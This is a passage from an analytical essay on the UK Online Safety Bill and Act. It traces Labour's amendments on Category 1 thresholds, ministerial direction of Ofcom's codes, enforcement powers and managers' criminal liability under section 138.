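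She conceded that nobody had liked the phrase "legal but harmful" and that free speech was "sacrosanct". But she said that people who are shouted down online lose their freedom to speak too. Her Labour colleague Charlotte Nichols said that someone had come to her office with a knife after reading antisemitic conspiracy theories. Collins answered that the bill covered threats and harassment. Nichols replied that the person had sent her no harassing messages beforehand, and that the material that had radicalised them would not have been an offence.

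Ministers called the new arrangement a "triple shield", under which platforms would remove illegal content, enforce their own terms and give adults tools to screen out certain lawful material. That afternoon Davies-Jones argued that the tools put the burden of safety on the user and could work alongside the old duties instead of replacing them. She proposed adding health misinformation, hateful extremism and false information about climate change to the material that the tools had to cover. The government's list in July had included harmful health content, and she asked why the government had removed it. The Act's list includes none of her three additions.

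### What Category 1 came to mean

When the committee reached the thresholds two days later, Scully explained that it was "no longer appropriate" to choose Category 1 services based on harm now that the adult duties had been removed. The category would instead cover the companies with the greatest influence over public debate, according to Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022). Ministers setting the thresholds would have to consider how "easily, quickly and widely" posts spread on a service.

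Davies-Jones accepted this group of amendments. It also let ministers consider features such as a service's business model as well as its size and functions, and she called this change a shift "in the right direction". She objected that it gave the secretary of state too much power, but she did not oppose the new test of how far posts spread, which would make it harder to bring small platforms in later.

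She also supported new clause 7, under which Ofcom would keep a public list of services with at least 75% of the users needed for Category 1. The list partly addressed her question in May about fast-growing platforms. She asked whether the changes would let Ofcom add small high-harm platforms to Category 1, and Scully did not say that they would.

Blackman therefore tried again with amendment 104, which would have required the regulations to put into Category 1 any user-to-user service that Ofcom judged to pose a "very high risk of harm", "regardless of the number of users". This was better drafted than her June amendments because it specified who would make the judgement and made clear that no size threshold would apply. Davies-Jones gave it Labour's "huge support".

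Blackman's main example was Kiwi Farms, a small forum whose users published the home addresses of transgender people. Some victims had moved to another continent to escape attack. She told the committee that internet companies had taken the site down, though it later returned. Scully said that anyone who did not want to use small harmful sites "can choose not to". This did not address the harm to Kiwi Farms' victims, who could suffer from its users' actions without ever visiting the forum.

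Collins replied more convincingly that most of what Blackman described was already illegal, and that a small extremist site would probably have very few terms of service for Ofcom to enforce. Removing the adult duties had weakened the case for her amendment. As the bill stood in June, the example forum would have had to assess the effect of its lawful racist material on adults if it were placed in Category 1. By mid-December, it would mainly have had to follow its own rules, which might permit almost everything, although it would also have had to offer filtering tools and report publicly on what it did. All four Opposition members present voted for amendment 104, which lost by 8 votes to 4.

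### One word in the House of Lords

The campaign moved to the Lords. On 18 July 2023, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2023) repeated Carnegie's warning about the "unmitigated risks" from such services in *Bringing small high-harm platforms into the Online Safety Bill*. That month Baroness Morgan of Cotes, a former Conservative culture secretary, won a vote against the government on amendment 245. It changed "and" to "or", so regulations could put a service in Category 1 because of its functions, without any minimum number of users. The change became part of the Act.

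Ministers could use the power but did not have to. It was also poorly suited to the purpose, since a dangerous forum can have the same functions as a harmless one. Members of a gardening forum can post anonymously and share pictures, just as 4chan's users can. A threshold based only on functions might have caught thousands of sites that nobody was worried about, whereas Blackman's amendments would have asked Ofcom to identify the dangerous ones.

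### What Labour did in office

Labour did not do in government what it had asked for in opposition. The regulations it made in 2025 put a service in Category 1 only if it meets one of two conditions:

- more than 34 million monthly users in the UK, and a system that recommends content
- more than 7 million monthly users in the UK, a system that recommends content, and a way for users to forward or share posts

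Both conditions start with a size threshold, and neither mentions risk. The technology department made the regulations while Davies-Jones was at the Ministry of Justice. But they set the kind of size cut-off she had called arbitrary in 2022, and they did not use the change that Baroness Morgan had won.

Ministers had two defences. They were relying on Ofcom's research and advice, submitted in February 2024, before Labour took office. The Act also required them to consider how widely posts spread, a test the committee had approved in December 2022. A small forum does badly on that test almost by definition. These points help explain the decision but are weaker as an excuse, because Labour had a large majority and could have amended the Act to let Ofcom designate services by risk, as Labour had urged the Conservatives to do.

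At first, ministers seem to have worried more about large services that did not belong in Category 1 than about small platforms. A member of the public quoted in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) said that, according to a High Court judgment, the minister Maggie Jones called a meeting in July 2024 about "outliers" such as Google Maps and eBay. When the regulations reached the Lords in February 2025, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a motion regretting that they left out small, high-risk services.

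The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, went to court for the opposite reason, complaining that the thresholds were broad enough to catch a non-profit encyclopedia. The High Court dismissed the claim in August 2025 (SCL, *High Court dismisses Wikimedia's claim judicial review case*, 2025) and left Ofcom to decide whether Wikipedia belonged in Category 1. According to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, ministers might have to amend the regulations or exempt some services if Ofcom correctly put Wikipedia in that category and it could no longer operate as a result. Wikimedia did not appeal.

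### The register

In June 2022 Davies-Jones worried that the duty to set up a register of services "as soon as reasonably practicable" was too vague. The Act kept the phrase, and the register appeared more than two and a half years after the Act passed. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* attributes about a year of the delay to the Wikimedia case.

Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* puts 11 services in Category 1, including Facebook, TikTok, X, Reddit and Roblox. Another 24 are in Category 2B, including Uber Eats and the exercise app Strava. Wikipedia is on the list of services approaching Category 1, a list that carries no extra duties. 4chan and BitChute are not listed at all. Ofcom explains in its *FAQs* (2026) that it is "not able to include" a service with too few British users, however risky, and that a place on the register does not mean a service is dangerous.

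The same document shows how the rules now apply to fast-growing platforms, which she had asked about. An established service enters a category only if its average number of users has been above the threshold for at least six months. Ofcom then has to assess it, and for the first register the final decisions came more than three months after the provisional ones. The provider has a month to appeal, and an appeal suspends the extra duties until a tribunal rules. A platform could therefore spend most of a year above the threshold before the extra duties applied. Even the 11 services now in Category 1 do not yet face all of these duties, because Ofcom published draft rules for several, including those on filtering tools and terms of service, only in July 2026.

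Small extremist forums have only the duties that apply to every service, as Ofcom said in 2022 they would. Those duties have some force, and in October 2025 Ofcom fined 4chan for failing to answer its requests for information. But recovering payments from overseas sites with no UK assets is "particularly challenging", according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to Keeley's Lords committee. Ofcom cannot currently get a court order to block a site solely because it has not paid.

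## Ofcom's powers and the criminal liability of managers

Labour wanted Ofcom to be more independent of ministers and to have stronger powers over companies. These aims were connected because a minister who can rewrite Ofcom's codes of practice also influences what Ofcom enforces.

### Ministers and the codes of practice

Under clause 40, Ofcom would submit each draft code to the secretary of state, who could direct Ofcom to change it "for reasons of public policy". The wording in the earlier draft of the bill was "government policy". Davies-Jones and John Nicolson of the SNP asked Philp what the difference was, but he did not explain it.

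At the evidence session on 24 May, according to Hansard, Bakhurst told Davies-Jones that ministers should be able to direct Ofcom on national security and terrorist content, but that the regulator had "some concerns" about the wider power. Companies can challenge Ofcom in court, where it has to show how and why it wrote a code as it did. Davies-Jones built on this point three weeks later, arguing that if Ofcom had based a draft code on the evidence, a direction to change it on policy grounds might look irrational, which would open the code to legal challenge.

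Nicolson moved amendment 84, which would have deleted the public policy ground. Davies-Jones supported him in the debate (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill (Ninth sitting)*, 2022). She pointed out that Ofcom already wrote codes for broadcasters without interference from ministers. The culture secretary had dealt with Russia Today, a matter of national security, through published letters to Ofcom.

Philp said that the government envisaged using the power only in exceptional circumstances, such as a pandemic, when a code might need to reflect the latest medical advice, for example on false claims about vaccines. He also listed three safeguards: a minister could normally use the power only when Ofcom submitted a code, could not use it to make a particular company do a particular thing, and would need Parliament to vote to approve any code the minister had changed. The pandemic example was reasonable,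 but it justified only a power to act on public health, which is much narrower than public policy. The vote in Parliament was a formal check, but a government with a majority rarely loses one.

Blackman asked Philp to commit to using the power only in exceptional circumstances, not just say that he envisaged this. She recalled that governments had once skipped a customary motion on Finance Bills because of the exceptional circumstances of an election, and had then stopped tabling it altogether. Philp declined because he did not want to bind a future secretary of state, so his assurance put no limit on the power once he had left office.

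The committee rejected amendment 84 by 9 votes to 5. All nine Conservatives present voted against it, including Dean Russell and Jane Stevenson. Nicolson had reminded them that they had put their names to committee reports recommending less power for ministers. Russell said that later discussions had reassured him.

Labour proposed an alternative in June as new clause 12, and again at report stage in July as new clause 2. The secretary of state would have had one month to send Ofcom "reasoned, evidence-based suggestions" for changing a code. Ofcom would have had to consider them and reply within a month, but could have rejected them. Ministers could have written no more than twice about each code, and both sides would have had to publish their letters. In Philp's example of a pandemic, a minister could have sent Ofcom the medical advice, and Ofcom would have had little reason to ignore it.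 The drawback was that a minister could not have forced Ofcom to change a code, even with good grounds.

Parliament narrowed the power, though it did not adopt Labour's clause. Section 44 of the Act lets the secretary of state direct Ofcom to change a draft code only for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. Public policy is no longer a ground, and the Act now imposes the limit that Philp would not promise on behalf of his successors.

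Labour sometimes objected to much weaker forms of influence. Clause 129 required Ofcom to consult the secretary of state before publishing guidance on enforcement, and Davies-Jones said this brought ministers "far too closely" into the system. Philp replied that Ofcom could disregard the minister's opinion. Blackman thought the bill gave ministers far too much power, but she agreed with Philp on this point and voted with the Conservatives. Labour's four members lost by 10 votes to 4. Blackman had the better of this argument, because a duty to consult ministers gives them much less influence than a duty to obey them would.

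### Enforcement against companies

To begin enforcement, Ofcom sends a company a provisional notice explaining what it seems to have done wrong and gives it a chance to reply. If Ofcom still finds a breach, it issues a confirmation decision, which can require the company to take specific steps and pay a fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

If a company ignores both the order and the fine, Ofcom can ask a court for an order against the businesses that its site depends on. A service restriction order requires firms such as payment providers to stop serving the site, and an access restriction order requires internet providers or app stores to block it.

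Amendments 50 and 51, which Davies-Jones moved on 21 June, would have let Ofcom seek either kind of order against a list of services in one application. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill (Thirteenth sitting)* (2022) records her telling the committee that there were 4 million to 5 million pornographic websites, too many for Ofcom to act against one at a time. She also warned of "domain hopping", in which a blocked site reopens at a new address. Major pornography companies had threatened to do this in Germany the year before.

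Philp answered that the civil procedure rules, which govern how English courts handle cases, already allowed one claim against any number of defendants. This was a better answer than most of his assurances because it relied on an existing rule rather than on what Ofcom might choose to do. It did not deal with domain hopping, but neither did the amendments, which would have covered only the sites on Ofcom's list. Davies-Jones still wanted the power written into the bill, but lost both votes by 9 to 5.

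Davies-Jones had also tried to widen what Ofcom could act on. Clause 103 let Ofcom order a company to use approved technology to find child abuse images, but Ofcom first had to consider several factors, including how prevalent the images were. Amendment 35 would have replaced "prevalence" with "presence". In the debate (Hansard, *Online Safety Bill (Twelfth sitting)*, 2022), Davies-Jones argued that prevalence was a poor test for new and livestreamed abuse, which detection tools miss, and that one image was "one too many". Philp said the change would let a single image trigger the power on almost every site. He overstated this, since Ofcom would still have had to weigh the other factors and judge an order proportionate. The amendment was defeated by 5 votes to 3.

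Her proposal to give independent researchers access to companies' data has had a better outcome. Amendment 52 would have made Ofcom write a code requiring companies to provide this access. The bill instead gave Ofcom two years to study the question, after which it could issue guidance. Davies-Jones said this would leave British researchers behind those in the European Union, whose Digital Services Act already provided for access. Philp wanted time to settle who counted as a genuine researcher and how to protect users' privacy. Keeley replied that the health service had already solved such problems with far more sensitive records. The committee rejected the linked amendment 53 by 5 votes to 3. Under a Labour government, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allowed ministers to set up a system of access by regulation.

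That afternoon she also spoke about content moderators. The day before, she had met Daniel Motaung, a former Facebook moderator in Kenya. His job had involved watching beheadings and the sexual exploitation of children for the equivalent of about $2 an hour, while moderators in the United States earned roughly $18. New clause 11 would have required companies to assess the risk of harm to moderators employed by their contractors. Philp accepted that there was a problem but said that a British communications regulator should not police working conditions in Kenya. His objection was reasonable, although the clause placed the duty on companies and did not require Ofcom to inspect workplaces there. The amendment that would have made the new duty enforceable was defeated 4 to 3, with four Conservatives and four Opposition members absent.

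The bill required Ofcom to set up an advisory committee on disinformation, and amendment 57 would have given the committee six months to report instead of 18. Blackman thought an early report would identify early problems, while Philp said six months was too short to reach clear conclusions. Davies-Jones lost the vote by 9 to 5, and lost by the same margin on amendment 58, which would have required a code of practice on disinformation. The Act kept the 18 months. That period starts only when the committee exists, so a shorter one would not have made Ofcom set it up sooner. Ofcom did not do so until 2025.

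Labour also wanted Ofcom to write a code on violence against women and girls. At second reading Davies-Jones cited research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that Instagram failed to act on 90% of the misogynistic abuse sent by direct message, even after users reported it (speech on Parallel Parliament). The Act requires Ofcom to publish guidance on harms that disproportionately affect women and girls, which it issued in November 2025. Guidance is weaker than a code because a company can ignore recommendations that go beyond its duties, while a company that departs from a code must still meet its duties another way.

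Individual users had no independent body to turn to when a platform rejected their complaint. In January 2023 Davies-Jones moved new clause 1, which would have required the secretary of state to report within six months on who might hear such appeals and whether platforms should pay for the system. The Act did not include that deadline, but it gave ministers the power to require the largest platforms to offer independent dispute resolution later.

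### Who approves a risk assessment

Labour made several proposals to hold managers personally responsible, the mildest of which involved no criminal liability. Amendment 14 would have required a company's board, or a named senior manager if it had no board, to approve the company's assessment of the risk from illegal content. Davies-Jones moved this amendment, and Keeley moved amendment 15, which applied the same rule to assessments of risks to children. Amendment 16 extended it to search engines.

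Davies-Jones said that approval at the top of a company would "hardwire" safety into its decisions. To explain why this might be necessary, Keeley cited evidence from Frances Haugen, who had leaked internal Facebook documents. Haugen had described flat corporate structures in which it was hard to tell who had made a decision, and teams at Meta that worked towards commercial targets instead of safety. According to Hansard, the joint committee on the draft bill had also recommended approval by the board.

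Philp agreed with the aim but thought the amendments unnecessary. Companies already had to consider how their governance affected the risk to users, and he said Ofcom's guidance was "very likely" to cover the involvement of senior staff. If managers were not engaged enough, Ofcom could order the company to change. The committee rejected the proposal.

Philp's prediction on this point was largely right. Ofcom's first codes, published in December 2024, recommend that every provider name a person who answers to its most senior governing body for compliance on illegal content. They also recommend that the governing bodies of large services carry out a yearly review of how the company manages risk. This is close to what Labour wanted, although companies do not have to follow the codes.

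### The offence of withholding information

The bill already contained a criminal offence for managers, but it applied only to Ofcom's demands for information. Ofcom could require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand. If the company then failed to comply, that manager could be guilty of an offence for not taking all reasonable steps to prevent that. Philp told the committee that a manager could face two years in prison if, for example, a platform refused to hand over its risk assessment.

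An executive who answered every question honestly faced no such risk, even if the answers showed that the service was harming children. The offence could also fall on the wrong person, since a compliance officer may be responsible for replying to Ofcom without controlling how the product works. *The Online Safety Bill* (2023), published in April by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, called the approach unconventional, and its title raised the possibility that Britain would become the world's riskiest place to be a compliance officer.

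Davies-Jones told the committee on 21 June that criminal liability should go beyond "information-related failures". New clause 17, which Labour supported at report stage on 5 December 2022, would have extended managers' personal liability to a company's failure to meet its duties under the bill.

In that debate she compared the proposal with the rules for finance and for health and safety. The comparison with health and safety was closer. When a company breaks British safety law through a director's consent, connivance or neglect, the director also commits an offence. In finance, regulators can fine or ban senior managers, but the specific offence for senior bank managers covers only reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

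There were serious objections to making managers criminally liable. Many of the bill's duties required "proportionate" measures, and a manager cannot easily know in advance what a court will consider proportionate. That uncertainty is much less tolerable when the penalty is prison than when it is a fine on the company. A manager who feared prosecution might also remove lawful posts to be safe, or a company might put its senior staff and investment in another country.

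David Davis, a Conservative who often spoke up for civil liberties, challenged Davies-Jones's claim that fines were a drop in the ocean. He put Google's turnover at $69 billion, which would allow a fine of almost $7 billion, according to Hansard (2022). That figure was about Google's revenue for a single quarter, so the maximum fine was roughly four times higher and his point was stronger than he realised. Davies-Jones answered that the aim was to put "people on the line". Her reply did not support her claim about fines, but it identified a separate problem, that shareholders pay a company's fine while the executive who made the decision may lose nothing. MPs rejected new clause 17 by 311 votes to 238.

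### The Conservative revolt of January 2023

Six weeks later, a group of Conservative backbenchers succeeded where Labour had failed. Miriam Cates and Sir William Cash led nearly 50 Conservative MPs in supporting a proposal tabled for 17 January. It was also numbered new clause 2 but was unrelated to Labour's clause on ministerial direction. With the Opposition's votes, they could have defeated the government.

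Their clause, printed in Hansard, was narrower than Labour's proposal because it covered only clause 11's duties to protect children. A company that failed to meet one of those duties would have committed an offence. So would a senior manager who had consented to the failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect, and the maximum sentence would have been two years in prison.

The government gave way before the vote and promised to amend the bill in the House of Lords. The amendment would create an offence, similar to one in a recent Irish law, for managers who ignored enforceable requirements to protect children. The rebels withdrew their clause. Davies-Jones replied that enforcement now covered fewer measures. The duties on content harmful to adults had been removed the previous month, so no form of managers' liability could apply to them.

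The offence is in section 138 of the Act, and a separate section on company officers extends it to managers. To convict a manager, prosecutors have to prove each of the following:

1. Ofcom gave the company a confirmation decision that ordered it to take a particular step.
2. The step related to child sexual abuse material or to certain duties to protect children.
3. The company did not do what the decision required and had no reasonable excuse.
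4. The manager consented to this failure, connived at it or caused it by neglect.

The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both.

Suppose Ofcom finds a video app recommending suicide content to 13-year-olds and orders the company to change its feed by a certain date. An executive who reads the order and postpones the work to protect advertising revenue could go to prison. Before the order, the executive would have committed no offence under section 138, regardless of how many children had seen the videos.

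This answers most of the objection about vagueness, because a manager can read exactly what Ofcom requires. It also gives managers less reason to delete lawful posts as a precaution. But it weakens the comparison with health and safety, because a safety inspector can prosecute a company for the original danger as well as for ignoring an order to remove it, while section 138 punishes only the failure to comply with an order. A company can therefore wait until Ofcom finishes its investigation and comply at the last moment, and its managers will avoid criminal liability under that section.

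No manager appears to have been prosecuted for either offence by late 2026. The duties to protect children took effect only in July 2025, and section 138 can apply only after Ofcom has completed an investigation and a company has defied its order. The information offence requires fewer steps, but when 4chan failed to answer Ofcom's requests, Ofcom fined the company. Many managers whom prosecutors might want to charge also live outside the United Kingdom.
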